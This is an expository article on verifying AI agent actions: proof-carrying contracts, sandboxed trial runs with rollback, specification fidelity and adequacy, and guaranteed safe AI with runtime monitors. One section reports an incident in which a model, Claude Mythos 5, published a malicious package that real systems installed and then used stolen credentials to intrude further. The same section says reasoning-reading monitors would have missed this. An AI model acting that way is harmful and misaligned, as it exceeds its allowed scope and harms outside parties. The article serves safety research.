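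None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. An email might instruct the agent to send a passport to a stranger, and the agent might try to obey. The statement the agent would have to prove is false, so the Airlock rejects the call without detecting the malicious instruction. But coverage requires that the agent have no other way to change the state. If it had its own copy of the payment credentials, it could make payments that the booking tool's relation doesn't describe.

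The theorem is about the recorded state. Carrying the guarantee over to the real world takes two further assumptions, fidelity and adequacy.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* relies on mathematics checked by the proof assistant Lean, rather than on trials like those of the other systems. It doesn't measure how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much useful work they complete. The booking needs only simple arithmetic, which existing software can prove automatically, but obligations about hidden information or several interacting services may be much harder to prove. If an agent can't find a proof, the limit still holds, but the task remains undone.

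### Running the action and inspecting the change

A proof needs a transition relation that covers everything the tool might do, and nobody has one for a shell script downloaded from the internet. The alternative is to run the script where its changes can be undone. Planarian's statepoints and Cordon's transactions are two examples.

The general idea is familiar from databases and file systems. The system saves or copies the current state s and runs the action. It then compares the resulting state s′ with s by testing a condition Accept(s, s′), for example that every changed file is on the list of permitted changes and that no file without a backup has disappeared. If the condition holds, the system makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it returns to s.

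With a trial run, the agent can test one actual outcome instead of proving a claim about every possible outcome. The earlier specification of compression allowed any size up to the original, so nobody could prove that compressing the cache would free enough space. After a trial, the agent can check the new size. A trial also reveals effects that the specifier overlooked. If cache has a second hard link, the first model of the disk predicts that deleting cache will reduce usage to 88 GB, but the disk still holds 94 GB after the trial deletion.

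The system should then keep the state it inspected. If it discards the trial and runs the action again on the real disk, the second run may produce a different result, for example because the script downloads a newer version of a program.

Comparing two states requires knowing where to look, because comparing whole disks is slow. A comparison also doesn't show which program made a change. Tether instead infers effects from system activity. An ordinary program has to go through the operating system to open, write or delete a file, or to connect to another computer, so its requests show what it touched even if its documentation is wrong. They show much less about what happens on the other computer.

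A trial can also conflict with other people's work. Suppose a colleague edits paper.tex on the same disk during the trial. If the system then restores the saved state, the colleague's edit is lost. If the agent works on a separate copy, the edit survives the trial, but the agent's version may overwrite it when the system makes the changes permanent. Database transactions handle such conflicts by making one side wait or start again. A system for agents needs a similar rule, but it can apply the rule only to programs whose changes it controls.

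### Why a sent message can't be rolled back

Rollback restores stored data, so it can undo only changes to data that the system controls. Once an email has arrived, deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove the copy on somebody else's server, and the recipient may have already read it.

The history variable Sent(s) from earlier in this article, the set of document–recipient pairs (d, r) disclosed so far, makes the argument precise. Every action, by the agent or by anyone else, satisfies

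    Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′)

because nothing that happens later can change what was sent. If (d, r) is in Sent(s), it is therefore in Sent for every later state. No sequence of actions leads back to a state without it, so there is no undo action to specify. A system that restored an old copy of its own log would only make the log false.

The system can instead hold the message in an outbox until a person or program has checked the rest of the work. This is easy if the agent doesn't need a reply. If the agent can't continue without a reply, such as a hotel's confirmation number, the system has to send the request before it can inspect the result. A simulated reply doesn't solve this, because the real hotel may be full.

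Some services offer a provisional step, such as a reservation that expires unless the customer confirms it. Otherwise, the only remedy is a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. The compensating action has its own precondition and ways to fail, and it leaves the first action in the history.

Reading can have the same problem. If a script reads a password and then requests a web address containing it, the password leaves the machine, but comparing files won't reveal this because no file has changed. To prevent the leak, a trial run has to block or hold network requests.

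### Choosing a check for each action

The approaches differ mainly in what somebody has to know before the action runs:

| Check | What somebody must know in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the precondition and the reply | The conditions a call relies on, and what a good reply looks like | Side effects that the reply doesn't mention, and harm done before the reply arrives |
| Check the order of calls | The rules, and how to read the relevant data | What each call actually does |
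| Require a proof | A relation covering every outcome, and a condition to preserve | Outcomes missing from the relation, and harm that the condition permits |
| Run, inspect, then keep or undo | How to restore the state, and which changes are acceptable | Effects outside the restorable part, and effects that come later |

All four methods depend on someone's judgment of what is acceptable. A trial run requires the least knowledge of the tool, but it requires control over everything the tool can change. A proof works even when effects can't be undone, so it suits payments and messages, but it requires a trustworthy description of the service.

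A single task can use several of these checks. For example, suppose an agent must clean up a full disk and email a report to the owner. It can run the cleanup script on a copy of the disk with the network switched off, and the system can compare the files before keeping the result. Meanwhile, the email waits in the outbox. To release it, the Airlock needs only a proof that the recipient is allowed to have the report. Under the disclosure rule given earlier, this means looking up one pair in a list.

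## Whether the specification matches the world

Suppose the Airlock releases the report because the owner's address is on the list of allowed recipients, but the owner left the company last month and a stranger now reads that mailbox. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the address is on the list. Every proof about an action is a proof about a model, and it protects people only if the model matches the world in the relevant ways.

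### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives three conditions for a specification to match the world. Let w be a configuration of the real world, including what merchants have charged and who has read which document, and let s be the specification's state. The relation ρ(w, s) means that s truly describes w. The description may be partial or cautious, so a ledger that records "at most €1,900" truly describes a world with charges of €1,700.

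    coverage:   E(i, s, s′)                      →  D(i, s, s′)
    fidelity:   ρ(w, s) ∧ reach(w, s, w′, s′)    →  ρ(w′, s′)
    adequacy:   ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s)                   →  Safe(w)

E(i, s, s′) means that a real call with input i can take the state from s to s′, and D is the transition relation in the tool's specification. The expression reach(w, s, w′, s′) means that, during an operation, the world can go from w to w′ while the state goes from s to s′. C is the condition the contract imposes on states, and Safe is the protection people want in the world.

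The Airlock's theorem already depends on the coverage assumption. Fidelity requires a true description to stay true as the world and the record change. Adequacy requires a world to be acceptable whenever an acceptable state truly describes it.

If a contract starts with a true description that satisfies C, then C stays true by the theorem. Fidelity keeps the description true, so Safe(w) holds at every moment by adequacy. The Airlock checks only the proofs for the calls, so somebody has to establish the three conditions beforehand.

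### A payment ledger

In the trip with a budget of €2,000, the booking tool enters each payment's maximum in a ledger before it contacts the payment provider. For payment j, let r_j be the maximum in the ledger, u_j the limit that the provider has set, and a_j the amount charged so far. The ledger truly describes the world if

    a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j     for every payment j

The contract requires the ledger entries r_j to add up to at most 2,000, and the family wants the charges a_j to add up to at most 2,000. No charge exceeds its ledger entry, so the contract is adequate: meeting it keeps the total charges within the family's limit.

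The specification matches the world only if the tool and the provider behave as it assumes. The tool must update the ledger before it contacts the provider. Otherwise, u_j would briefly be 1,000 while r_j was still 0, and a merchant could charge the customer with nothing in the ledger to account for it. The tool must also never lower an entry, and the provider must refuse any charge above its limit.

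Now suppose the ledger stands at €900, all of it charged, and the agent books a hotel for at most €1,000. The Airlock accepts a proof that the total will be €900 or €1,900. Here are three ways in which the booking can still go wrong, if merchants charge as much as they can:

| What goes wrong | Ledger total | Total charged | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool records and sends the payment twice | €2,900 | €2,900 | Coverage |
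| The provider adds a €130 fee on top of the limit | €1,900 | €2,030 | Fidelity |
| The agent pays a fraudster instead of a hotel | €1,900 | €1,900 | Adequacy |

In the first case, the ledger is accurate but reaches a total that the tool's relation excludes, so somebody has to fix the tool or widen the relation. In the second, the ledger behaves as specified but no longer bounds the charges. Recording each limit plus the largest possible fee would fix this. The hotel would then need an entry of €1,130, and the Airlock would reject the booking. In the third, the ledger is accurate and within budget, but the family also wanted its money to go only to approved merchants, so the contract needs another clause.

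An investigator can find which condition failed by first checking whether the state still described the world when the harm occurred. If it didn't, fidelity failed. If it did, and the state satisfied the contract, adequacy failed. If the state described the world but violated the contract, either the tool's relation left out that state, which is a failure of coverage, or something else broke, such as the proof checker.

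A proof of adequacy can reveal the missing clause about merchants only if somebody has included approved merchants in the definition of Safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so every call can comply and the trip can still be useless. The paper suggests having a program search for surprising acceptable states like this one and show them to the parties before they sign. The search can expose an omission, but it can't show that none remain.

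Making one condition easier to meet can make another harder. A record that a hotel sent a confirmation stays true even after a cancellation, so fidelity is easy, but the record doesn't guarantee a room. A record that the hotel is holding a room until Friday supports the conclusion that a room is available, but it stays true only if the hotel keeps holding the room. The agent also has to know that Friday hasn't passed, which it can't tell from an old clock reading.

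The conditions need different kinds of support. Someone can prove from the booking tool's code that it writes the ledger entry first. The provider's promise to refuse excess charges concerns another company's system, so the family has to get evidence, find a provider who will answer for failures, or accept the risk. A refund compensates the family for a broken promise but doesn't make the fidelity condition true.

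### Requirements engineering and the limits of correctness

The distinction between a machine and its environment predates AI agents. The university course page *Terminology* collects definitions from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The environment is the part of the real world that matters to a project, and the machine is the computer system that the project will connect to it. A designation informally describes what a formal term means in the environment.

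On Zave's account, requirements concern only the environment. The family cares about its money and not about the ledger. To justify a specification, one therefore has to combine it with knowledge of the environment:

    specification ∧ domain knowledge  →  requirement

For the trip, the specification limits the ledger total, the domain knowledge is that charges never exceed their ledger entries, and the requirement limits the charges. The argument has the same form as adequacy. Its weakest point may be the designation of "charge". If it doesn't include a foreign-exchange fee that appears on a later bank statement, the family can overspend even if all the formulas are correct.

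Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, considered a more dangerous case. In 1960, the American ballistic missile warning system reported a moonrise as a massive missile attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). Smith asked what a proof of that system's correctness would have been worth. A proof can relate a program to a model, but not the model to the world. In the terms above, fidelity failed because the system's state described an attack while the world contained only a rising moon.

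*The Moonrise Problem*, a forum post about Smith's paper, concludes that no amount of program verification would solve this problem. That is true of verification alone, but writing down the assumed relation between radar echoes and missiles could have led somebody, such as an astronomer, to ask what else returns an echo. A formal method can expose the assumption in this way, though it can't answer the question.

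The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, in a passage that egdaylight quotes on a blog, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". This limit applies to proofs of adequacy too, since they relate a formal ρ and C to a formal Safe. Leveson also attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. If that holds for agents, better proof checkers will prevent few accidents unless people also examine what the proofs assume.

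### A simulation with an internet connection

In the evaluation mentioned earlier under effect types, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after being given a false description of its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left it available.

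The model found setup instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name, which stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure.

If we treat the prompt in the incident Anthropic describes as the state, fidelity failed before the model did anything, because the prompt described a closed network and the network was open. This is only an analogy, since a prompt isn't a formal specification and Anthropic doesn't analyze the incident in terms of coverage, fidelity and adequacy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* separately requires that the operation that starts a contract leave a true description of the world, whatever the world was like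 before. For a sealed environment, that means trying to reach outside addresses from inside it before the exercise begins. Anthropic writes that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the hidden information. In a closed network this would have been harmless, because the model couldn't have reached any outside system. With the network open, no rule protected outsiders. A rule that seems redundant can be worth keeping in case an assumption about the environment is false.

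Anthropic first attributed the attacks largely to the model's belief that everything it encountered was part of the simulation, but withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. When investigators replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning was biased toward continuing the task and that it acted recklessly.

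This finding is evidence against the idea that an agent will notice and report a false description. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks whether a description matches the environment therefore needs evidence other than the model's reasoning, such as a log of network connections.

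### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious proposal for using models of this kind. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, produced by three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
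- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing how well the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The AI system does not need to be interpretable, because the verifier can check its outputs. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. The proposed applications range from translating computer code to screening orders for synthetic DNA and stabilizing the climate. A world model for code translation contains little more than conditions on the program's inputs and assumptions about attackers, while one for stabilizing the climate has to describe the atmosphere and the effects of intervening in it.

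No such model will be exactly right, and Dalrymple and colleagues handle uncertainty in several ways. Where data are informative, the verifier can use many possible models T and weight each by its probability. Where probabilities would be guesswork, as with human behavior, the model can specify a set B of possible behaviors, and the guarantee has to hold for each one. Combining the two gives a requirement such as

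    Σ_T P(T | data) × P(harm | T, b)  ≤  δ     for every b in B

where δ is the largest acceptable risk.

Suppose a delivery robot can stop within 1 meter on a dry floor and within 2 meters on a wet one, and the floor is wet 1% of the time. If the model allows people to step out at any distance from 1.5 meters upward, the worst case is a 1% risk of collision. If the model instead assumes that only one person in 100 steps out closer than 2 meters, whether or not the floor is wet, the risk falls to 0.01%. The lower figure is right only while people keep behaving as they did in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, which is a reason to prefer the more cautious model that allows any distance from 1.5 meters upward.

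The verifier can also allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most ε at each step. If the system provably satisfies its specification for n steps relative to the model, it should do so in the real world with probability at least

    (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period and requiring a new verification before it continues. But ε has to come from experience with the model, and such experience is scarcest in new situations.

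*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes one form this approach had taken by 2026. It limits the world model to what an agent's tools and the connected services can change, and it needs no model of the agent's reasoning. The verifier has also become more practical. According to the same paper, language models now find formal proofs at scale, and a 2026 project used one to develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. But a better prover doesn't correct errors in the world model. The paper leaves open whether people can, at an acceptable cost, write contracts that capture what they want.

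### People, biology and open environments

Critics of guaranteed safe AI can object that the most important dangers involve things nobody can model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

Specifying a set of possible human behaviors avoids having to predict what a person will do. This approach assumes that the set includes whatever people actually do, and that some useful action is safe for every behavior in the set. Both assumptions are plausible for a robot in a corridor, because a person can move only so fast. They conflict for a chatbot that gives medical advice. If the set includes every possible reaction to good advice, it includes taking ten times the dose, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. The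 set could exclude such reactions, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover the people who have them.

In biology, even a perfect model of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to measure. A verifier for DNA orders would need a model connecting sequences to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues point to narrower tasks that don't require such a model, such as building a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make pathogens on a given list. This approach assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine and that the list includes every sequence that matters. A machine that made a new pathogen missing from the list would still satisfy the specification, so the proof doesn't establish that the machine is safe.

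Guarantees about a narrow domain are strongest when a physical constraint keeps it narrow. An agent with no network connection can't publish a package, even if no one understands its reasoning. That guarantee doesn't hold if the specification leaves out a connection that exists.

Open environments may be too complex or chaotic for any accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such a system can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This inference is doubtful, because an agent needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of every action it approves. Even if an AI system contains an accurate model, people may not be able to inspect it. An agent can also do damage without an accurate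 model, as Mythos 5 did while describing the real internet as a simulation.

They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one, since outsiders can then challenge particular assumptions, but stating an assumption is no reason to expect it to be true. Methods also differ in how much they assume. Cutting off a network requires far fewer assumptions than predicting what an agent will do on it.

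The remaining option is to watch for errors while the system runs. A monitor compares the model's predictions with observations, and if they diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. Switching the system off isn't always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup that can bring it to a stop. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup its own smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions.

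This works only if the error shows before the harm occurs and there is enough time to respond:

    time to detect the error + time to reach a safe state  <  time until harm

If the monitor takes half a second to detect a failed prediction and the car then takes three seconds to stop, any harm has to be more than 3.5 seconds away when the prediction first fails. The backup's model also has to hold in the situation where the main one failed. An icy road, for example, can make both models wrong if they assume the same braking distance. When an agent sends a confidential document to the wrong person, the time until harm may be close to zero, and there is no safe state to return to.
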